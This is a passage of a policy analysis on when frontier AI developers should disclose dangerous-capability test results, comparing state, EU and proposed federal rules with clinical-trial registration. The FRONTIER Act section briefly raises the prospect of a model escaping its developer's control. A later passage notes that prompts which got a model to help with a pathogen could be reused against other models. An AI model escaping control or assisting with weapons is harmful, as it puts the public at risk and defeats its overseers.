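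Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the company has met the law's requirements for its framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

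| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Statement about the company before it develops a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each model | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the state agrees | Every three months |
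| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

### The European Union's earlier notice

The EU AI Act can require a developer to report a particular model before it has finished training it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know this before training ends. The notice shows that the model is large, but it need not include test results. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

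The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out more detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and then a report on each model by the time they place it on the EU market. If they need longer, they can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one.

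The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore gets a fuller account of a new model than California's officials do, but California gives the public a firmer right to a summary.

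The code's incident deadlines depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day limit covers the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code plans to release a model in both the United States and Europe. The table lists the model's stages beside those of a clinical trial.

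| Date | What happens | Similar stage of a trial | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company commits to a training run that will cross both thresholds | Before the first participant enrols | A notice to the European Commission by 15 February; statements about the company must already be on file in New York and Illinois |
| 1 June 2027 | Training ends and staff start to use the model | Trial under way | Nothing new |
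| 20 June 2027 | An assessment of internal use finds that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon | Completion | A confidential summary to the three states, by about 20 September on the usual schedule |
| 1 December 2027 | The company releases the model | Approval | A public report by the same day; the full report to the AI Office by 22 December at the latest |

The public would learn of the June finding 164 days later, and the company could redact details from the report. If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a report, and only state officials would receive the summary. The rules have no equivalent of the American deadline for reporting trial results, which applies even to abandoned drugs.

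### Tests without a recorded plan

A drug company has to name a trial's primary outcome near the start of the trial. The closest equivalent for AI is the safety framework, in which the developer describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But a framework covers many models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to specify which questions the testers will ask a particular model, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets or what score will count as crossing a threshold.

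These choices can change the result greatly. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a model has a 10% chance of completing each one on a single attempt. With one attempt per task, it will complete about two. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of completing a given task at least once rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it will complete about 13. A developer that chooses the number of attempts after seeing both results can truthfully report either, and a reader who sees only the lower score may conclude that the model is harmless.

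The state laws provide some protection against this. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. But if the framework doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose the more flattering number without breaking it. The Illinois auditors may have the same difficulty.

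A developer could also raise a threshold after a model has crossed it. SB 53 would require the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so readers could see the change, but they might not know that a test result had prompted it. Signatories to the EU code describe in their frameworks when they will evaluate models, and they explain the tests in the later model report. They do not have to file a plan for each test beforehand.

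### Attempts to replace the state laws

Congress has not overridden the state laws, although the federal government has opposed them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main federal efforts against them over the past year. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

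Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, and EPIC argues the same about the commission. In August, KPMG thought it was unclear whether the administration would challenge the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Bills in Congress would mostly keep the same timing. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a draft that includes California's requirement to report at deployment, its 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, and its grounds for redaction. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the draft would also require audits twice a year by state-licensed specialist organisations.

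Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with an official at the Commerce Department. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the registry would be public. Like New York's list, the registry would record developers rather than models or tests. Unlike SB 53, the bill would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if it harmed nobody.

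The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a narrower version that would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines. If Congress passed the narrower version, New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline, but someone would have to decide which state rules count as more protective.

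### Commercial secrets in the drafting of the rules

Developers had asked for protection of commercial information before California passed its law. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Belfield (2025) reports in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that the companies promised to be open with the public unless doing so would increase the dangers or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the public benefit. They would still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

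This position was more moderate than the one drug companies took in 2005, because under it the public benefit could outweigh some commercial harm. But the promise let each company judge the balance for itself, with no deadline for publishing what it held back.

In California, industry's broader complaint was about the scope of regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. CCIA, a technology trade association, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk (*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, 2025). Newsom then appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's recommendations, and a California State Assembly committee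 analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Winshell reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, and traded away provisions on safety and liability (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025).

The redaction clause gives developers much of the protection they had sought in Seoul. It is more generous in letting a developer remove a trade secret without weighing the secret's value against the public benefit, but stricter in normally requiring the developer to say that it has removed something and explain why.

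Supporters of disclosure argued that openness and competition can be compatible. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declared that greater transparency can advance competition as well as accountability and public trust. It also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. If the leading companies publish this material by choice, a general summary probably does them little competitive harm. The same inference does not extend to detailed test results, which a company can leave out of a voluntary report.

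Others defend disclosure as a way to learn what further rules are needed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that legislating too early may lock in bad rules and that waiting may leave the public exposed. They would let companies design their own safety practices and give governments the means to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

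### Proposals for a model registry

Some researchers have proposed registries that would cover models rather than companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) draws on registries for drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials, and mentions the FDA's role in clinical trials. It proposes that each country's government run its own registry. Developers would register a frontier model before its public release, then confirm or update the entry twice a year.

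The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount and origin of its training data, its general design and its security. The developer would also describe any evaluations it had run and their results. It would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard. For a family of similar models, it could keep full entries for only the most capable.

Under this proposal, registration would be due before public release, so a model that stays inside the company would not need an entry. SB 53 has the same gap. The developer would also file its test methods with the results, so a reader could not tell whether it had chosen the methods after seeing the results.

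The registry would be "pragmatically confidential", so governments would see more than the public. In a summary of the proposal, McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that information that is commercially sensitive or could be hazardous needs careful handling.

The proposed method of enforcement is more unusual. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it, and the government could fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover. An unregistered model would therefore lose customers, much as an unregistered trial could not be published in the leading journals. The threat of losing customers would not deter a company that used its model only internally.

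### Disclosure before training

Belfield's paper proposes the earliest disclosure, before training begins. Companies would share eight kinds of information with the public or with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield suggests choosing the audience for each item by weighing its commercial sensitivity against the public benefit, but does not make firm assignments.

| Information shared before training | Possible objection | How others could use it |
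|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals could change their own release plans | Safety institutes could reserve staff for testing |
| Expected computing power | Reveals costs and likely performance | Governments would know that a model will cross a legal threshold |
| Description of the training data | Good data that rivals lack is an advantage | Biological data could warn of dangerous abilities |
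| Expected capabilities and risks | Reveals likely performance | Governments could prepare before release |
| Plans to monitor the model during training | Could expose security weaknesses | Shows whether the company is watching for surprises |
| Location, ownership, power source and size of the computing clusters | Reveals costs and might attract attacks | Governments would know where large training runs take place |
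| Security measures | Could help attackers | Governments could see which companies need help |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | None raised in particular | Readers could later check that the tests took place as promised |

The first objection resembles the drug companies' warning in 2005 that a rival would use a registry entry to reach the market first. The concern is plausible for AI, since a competitor that knows when a model will finish training could bring forward the release of one it has already built. Belfield gives no example of this. Training data may also be sensitive for a reason unrelated to competition. Belfield notes allegations that companies want to hide copyrighted material they collected without permission, because disclosure could provide evidence for lawsuits.

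Belfield argues that the paperwork would be a small burden, since companies already have all this information before they begin an expensive training run. For the riskier items, a company could publish a short assurance and give the details to its government. For example, it might state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments and tell officials the precise level of protection.

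Several of the items can also be used to check each other. A model's capabilities depend roughly on how much computing power and data its developer uses, so someone who knows these figures and the length of the training run can judge whether the developer's forecast is realistic. If a developer announced an enormous training run but predicted only a slight improvement, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

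Readers could also compare the forecast with the later results. Naming the testers in advance would make it harder for a company to quietly drop an outside evaluation or cut it short. But Belfield's list is not a full test plan, because the company would not have to name the tests or the scores that would cause concern.

The United States once had a rule closer to this proposal. Belfield lists Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, among the existing requirements to share some information before training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

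### An "AI ClinicalTrials.gov"

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes a broader system named after the American trial registry. Before releasing new AI products and major updates, organisations would register them and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects. The proposal covers more than frontier models and focuses more on harms such as anxiety and depression than on weapons. The assessments could be small pilot studies, simulations or longer studies that follow users over time.

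Despite its name, the system would work partly like drug approval. A developer could release a high-risk product only if it met safety and trust thresholds set in advance, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov does not decide whether anyone may sell a drug. Setting the thresholds beforehand would stop a developer from lowering them after a poor result. But in the one-page outline, Hill does not say whether the developer must register before beginning the assessment or only before releasing the product, who could read the entries, or whether a company could keep any part of them secret.

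## Applying the trial rules to the timing of AI capability disclosure

The trial rules fit AI only in part. Like drug companies, AI developers see their results first, can choose which ones to show, and warn that rivals would copy whatever they publish. But AI developers work far faster, depend less on patents, and sometimes discover things that would be dangerous to publish. A delay equal to a fifth of a drug's development time could keep an AI result secret until several newer models had replaced the one tested.

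### What the two fields share

A frontier developer can keep what it knows more private than a drug company can. By the time a trial starts, an ethics committee, hospital staff and the first participants know about it. An AI developer can train and test a model without outside help, and unless a rule such as the EU's early notice applies, nobody else has to know that the model exists.

Once the developer releases a model, anyone with access can test it, often within hours, whereas hardly anyone can afford to repeat a phase 3 trial. Outsiders still can't check everything, because released models usually have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, and only the developer can easily test without them. But the gap between what the developer knows and what outsiders know is widest before release. A deadline modelled on the American one for trial results, which falls a year or more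 after the data are in, would often come after much of that gap had closed.

Selective reporting is also easier in AI. A large trial takes years, so a company runs only a few, but an AI developer may be able to repeat a test in an afternoon and report only the run that looks safest. The case for recording a test plan beforehand doesn't depend on how long development takes, so it applies to AI almost unchanged.

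The claim that rivals would copy disclosed work is harder to compare between drug trials and AI. Drug companies eventually had some proof of harm, because a few lost patents over registry entries, but no study seems to have traced a copied trial to a registry. AI developers have had much less time to collect examples.

### Where the comparison is weaker

A drug company normally keeps its patent on the molecule after publishing its results, while AI developers rely more on secrecy, which disclosure weakens. But the clearest harm from disclosure in the drug industry happened because companies relied on patents, and a developer that never meant to patent a capability can't lose a patent by disclosing it.

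WHO justified its strict rule partly by what researchers owe to trial participants, who freely accept a risk so that others can learn from it. An AI model has no such participants, and the people it might harm haven't agreed to the risk. WHO's argument therefore doesn't transfer directly, but people who face a risk without their consent surely have some claim to be told about it. That is a reason to tell a regulator early, since a regulator can act for them. It is a weaker reason to tell everyone early if most people could do nothing with the news.

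Trial secrets were also hard to keep because participants could describe their treatment to anyone. A developer can use contracts to bar its employees and outside testers from discussing an AI system's capabilities, so those capabilities may stay secret longer unless a rule requires disclosure.

A table of trial results seldom helps anyone hurt people, but a report on a dangerous capability might. If a developer published the exact questions that got its model to help with a pathogen, readers could try them on a similar model with weaker safeguards. Even a bare statement that the model passed the test could help thieves decide which weights to steal. But the statement is much less dangerous than the questions, so a rule can treat them differently. The public could learn on a fixed date that a model had crossed a threshold, while the working details stayed with the regulator indefinitely.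 The EU similarly keeps the manufacturing details of drugs secret permanently.

Disclosures about frontier models also reach foreign governments and the developers they support. A foreign drug company that wants to sell in the United States must follow many of the same trial rules as its American competitors. A foreign AI developer that doesn't do business there could read American reports and publish nothing in return. It might also learn from them that it is behind and speed up its work. This objection to disclosure is strongest for models that are still secret, because a foreign developer can often learn as much from using a released model as from reading about it.

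Finally, AI developers publish on their own websites, so no editor can turn them away as a medical journal can. Pressure from business customers wouldn't affect models that a company keeps for its own use. A rule for such models would have to rely on inspections and fines, and the FDA's record suggests that fines achieve little if the regulator rarely pursues them.

### Adjusting the delays for speed

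In 2005 the biotechnology industry said that bringing a product to market took 15 years on average. The longest ordinary delay for American trial results is three years (12 months plus two years), a fifth of that time.

AI developers move much faster. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google released four models in the seven weeks up to 18 November 2026, or about one every 12 days. The four models were not four generations of technology. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index for comparing models, one point more than Google's previous model, and cost about 17% less per task. It is more cautious to assume that a developer releases a substantially new model every 120 days. The table shows four trial rules scaled down in the same proportion.

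| Trial rule | Share of 15 years | Same share of 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| US registration, within 21 days of the first enrolment | 0.4% | 11 hours |
| US results, within 12 months | 7% | 8 days |
| US results with a certified delay, up to three years | 20% | 24 days |
| Former EU deferral, up to seven years after the trial | 47% | 56 days |

The 24-day figure depends on the assumed drug development time and interval between AI models. If a drug takes 10 years, at the low end of the usual estimates, three years is 30% of the total, which is equivalent to 36 days. xAI's first four generations of Grok came out about 200 days apart on average, and a fifth of that is 40 days. All three periods are under six weeks. If a law kept the three-year period unchanged, a developer on a 120-day cycle could release about nine newer models before it had to publish results for the first.

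The calculation is only a guide to commercial protection. It depends on a head start losing its value faster when the whole industry moves faster, which is plausible. But people who have to respond to a danger don't speed up in proportion. An official can't do much with a filing in 11 hours, and a health service that has to prepare for a new biological threat may need months. The shorter the model cycle, the larger the share of it that officials will spend reading and checking filings, so they need the information early even if the public gets it later.

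### Whether better-informed rivals take more risk

The studies of drug companies examined whether disclosure helped or slowed rivals. Another worry in AI is that a developer that knows how close its rivals are will cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is their enmity, a measure of how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to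 everyone.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level to the lead divided by e. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time, while a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

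Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that total ignorance is always safest. But a developer that tests its models can't remain ignorant of its own capability, and it would be reckless to stop testing. A disclosure rule mainly affects whether developers know each other's capabilities. Publication makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows of the table, makes no difference in the third, and makes it safer in the fourth, where teams are less worried about losing and can gain a lot by skimping on precautions.

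The model also leaves out most of the reasons for disclosure. It has no regulator who could respond to a warning, no public that could prepare, and only one race. It can show that publication has a drawback, but not whether the benefits outweigh it.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study states that race to adopt a dangerous military technology, with the same three levels of information. They agree that knowledge of a close rival can increase the danger, but they put more weight on the opposite effect, in which states that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how decisive a small lead is, whereas the highest score always wins in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

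The effect of publishing a test result should therefore depend on what it reveals. If it shows that one developer is a year ahead, the leader has time to be careful and the others may stop trying to catch up, but if it shows two developers level, both may take less care over safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe choices, which is some experimental support for also worrying about the developer in second place.

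Secrecy can make a race worse too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the better of their two models gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high enough, they can hold each other to the pace of safety research, because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing.

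This arrangement depends on companies noticing when a rival cheats. If a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can race until then without a response from its rival. Suppose safety research moves at half of the companies' top speed and the rival keeps to that pace. A company that races in secret for 120 days gains a lead worth 60 days of full-speed work. If it could hide its progress for only 30 days, the lead would be worth 15 days.

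An example with invented numbers shows how the lag changes the incentive. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. The discount rate is 3, and the rate of disaster is 0.75 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Under the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh, a company that keeps to the safe pace earns 0.400. A company that breaks away earns 0.364 if its rival notices at once, but 0.418 if the rival takes half a unit of time to notice. Breaking away is more profitable than keeping to the safe pace once the lag exceeds about 0.27 units.

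The paper concludes that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A report that only a regulator could read wouldn't bring this benefit, because each company has to know that its rival is keeping to the pace. But the regulator could tell each company whether the other had stayed within an agreed limit, without sharing the test results.

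Faster information isn't always better, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a related model in which stopping is irreversible. It finds that slow detection can keep both companies racing until there is a disaster, but that a company able to see quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Drug companies may have held back trials after 2017 for a similar reason, but an AI company that waits is continuing the dangerous work.

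The models give different results partly because they deal with different kinds of knowledge. When nothing restrains either developer, knowing that a rival is close encourages a developer to cut corners. If they have an agreement, a developer can keep to it more easily when it knows that its rival is doing so. A published capability report can provide both kinds of knowledge, so its effect on the race depends on whether the developers have an agreement to check.

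### A disputed proof and a voluntary release

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 bears on what rivals can learn from each other. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported a complaint from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had unpublished work on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work.

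OpenAI denies seeing the work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) also reports that the company denies any ties to other research. *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) describes the credit as murky.

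The dispute shows why a hint might be worth more to a rival in AI than in medicine, although copying hasn't been proven and no law required anyone to publish anything. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours. In 2005 the journal editor Jeffrey Drazen could reply to drug companies that a rival who copied their plan would always be behind, because a trial takes years whoever runs it. But an AI developer with enough computing power might hear of a promising direction and finish first within the same week.

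A capability report reveals less than that, because it describes what a model can do, not how to build it or which line of research to follow. But the case is still a reason against publishing detailed research plans before the work starts.

OpenAI did the opposite on 22 November, when it published a record of its progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that all developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the release "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

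The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Outsiders drew conclusions from it within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains.

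Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the release, concludes from the record that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. A competitor could use that conclusion to decide where to spend its money. Because the record includes one internal model, the competitor could also see that OpenAI had a stronger model than any it had released. None of this reveals how OpenAI improved its models. Similarly, with the breast cancer drug in the earlier examples, a rival would learn that the drug worked better each year, but not its formula.

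The release shows that a leading developer can judge that the public benefit of disclosure outweighs the commercial cost. *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls that cost real, and the release doesn't show that it is small. It is too early to tell whether any rival gained from the release.

Companies also have selfish reasons to disclose. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several suggested by earlier researchers, such as showing strength, persuading cautious competitors to give up, and creating prior art that blocks other people's patents. A record of accelerating progress would serve the first two purposes well, whatever OpenAI intended. A company whose progress had stalled would have less reason to publish, so voluntary disclosure can skew the public record toward success, just as a journal does when it prints only successful trials.

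OpenAI also chose the measure and the test data itself, when it already had the scores. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining, and that differences in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between companies. It still urges Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. None of these scores would show whether a model can help with a weapon.

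### One model under four rules

A hypothetical model, Kestrel, illustrates the effect of different deadlines. Its developer releases it 120 days after training starts.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days from the test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training begins | 70 before |
| 10 May | A test finds that Kestrel can give expert help with a biological weapon | 0 |
| 17 May | Staff start to use Kestrel inside the company | 7 after |
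| 29 June | The company releases Kestrel with safeguards against such requests | 50 after |
| 27 September | A rival's model becomes equally capable | 140 after |

Lawmakers could choose among four rules. The first copies trial registration and requires a public test plan on the day training begins. The second requires publication of the result at release. The third copies the American deadlines for trial results. The fourth is a version of escrow in which the developer files the result with a regulator within three days, and the regulator publishes it at release or 90 days after the filing, whichever comes first.

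| Rule | Regulator waits for the result | Public waits for the result | The same waits if Kestrel is never released | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication at the start | No result due | No result due | No result due | The planned tests, the timing and the expected scale, 210 days before it catches up |
| Publication at release | 50 days | 50 days | Neither ever learns | The result, 90 days before it catches up |
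| Trial deadlines | 366 days | Up to 396 days | 1,095 days for the regulator, up to 1,125 for the public | Nothing until after it has caught up |
| Sealed filing | 3 days | 50 days | 3 days for the regulator, 93 for the public | The result, 90 days before it catches up |

The longer waits in the third row apply if the developer certifies a delay one day before its results are due, as a drug company is allowed to. The developer could do this only before releasing Kestrel, if release is treated as the equivalent of a drug's approval.

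A rule requiring publication at the start gives the public a plan but no results, because none exist on 1 March. To let readers compare the plan with what the developer later reports, the law would need a second deadline for the results, as the trial rules have. The rival learns a good deal about timing but little about how Kestrel works.

The main difficulty is that developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said of OpenAI's record that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A test plan written in advance might therefore leave out a test that turns out to matter. The developer could add it later if the public entry showed the date of the change, much as trial registries handle amended plans.

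**Publication at release.** Current state laws in the United States come closest to this rule, although they also require confidential summaries about internal use. The rule is simple, and it informs people at about the time they can first use the model. In the example, however, staff use Kestrel for 43 days before anyone outside the company learns of the result. A company can also keep a capability hidden for longer by delaying the release.

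Publication could shorten the developer's lead over its rival. Suppose, generously to the company, that reading the result saves the rival a third of the time it still needs. Without publication, the developer would lead for 90 days after release. Publishing at release would save the rival 30 days and cut the lead to 60. Publishing on 10 May, the day of the test, would save the rival about 47 days and cut the lead to 43. Waiting until release would therefore preserve 17 days of the lead. The real difference may well be smaller, since a report that a model can help with a biological weapon doesn't explain how to build a better model.

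**The trial deadlines** protect the developer most and would be hard to justify. By 27 September 2027 the rival has caught up, so secrecy no longer protects any lead. The public might still have to wait another 256 days, until 9 June 2028, and by then the developer would probably have released two newer models. The regulator would wait almost as long as the public, because sponsors submit trial results for publication, not as an early warning. A drug regulator can rely on its own review of the evidence before a product goes on sale, but most AI regulators conduct no such review.

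One advantage of the trial deadlines over publication at release is that they eventually cover a model that never leaves the company, because they run from the date the data are collected. Lawmakers could keep that starting date and allow less time for disclosure.

Under the **sealed filing** rule, the regulator learns of the result on 13 May, four days before staff start to use Kestrel. It can question the developer, ask for stronger security or warn the health authorities. The public waits no longer than it would if the developer published at release, and the rival learns nothing sooner. If the company never releases Kestrel, the finding still becomes public on 11 August. This fixes the main fault of the escrow proposals for drugs, which would have left abandoned drugs hidden.

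The rule depends heavily on the regulator, though. For 47 days, officials would know about a danger that the public didn't. If they lacked the expertise to understand the report, or the power to act on it, the early filing would achieve nothing and nobody outside could tell. Their files would also hold every frontier developer's most sensitive test results, which would make them an obvious target for foreign spies. A mistake like the EMA's accidental release of trial documents in 2022 could expose instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. The developer could reduce that risk by filing the finding and keeping the most dangerous details on its own premises for officials to inspect.

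The fixed limit would also be contentious. With a limit of 24 days, the figure from the speed calculation, the finding would become public on 6 June, 23 days before release. If publication again saved the rival a third of its remaining time, the developer's lead after release would be 52 days instead of 60. Under the shorter limit, the public would learn about the risk while the company was still using Kestrel internally, which matters if outsiders could press for more safeguards. Anyone who might want to steal the model would also learn about its most dangerous ability before release. A longer limit reduces that danger only if the developer uses the time to improve its security.
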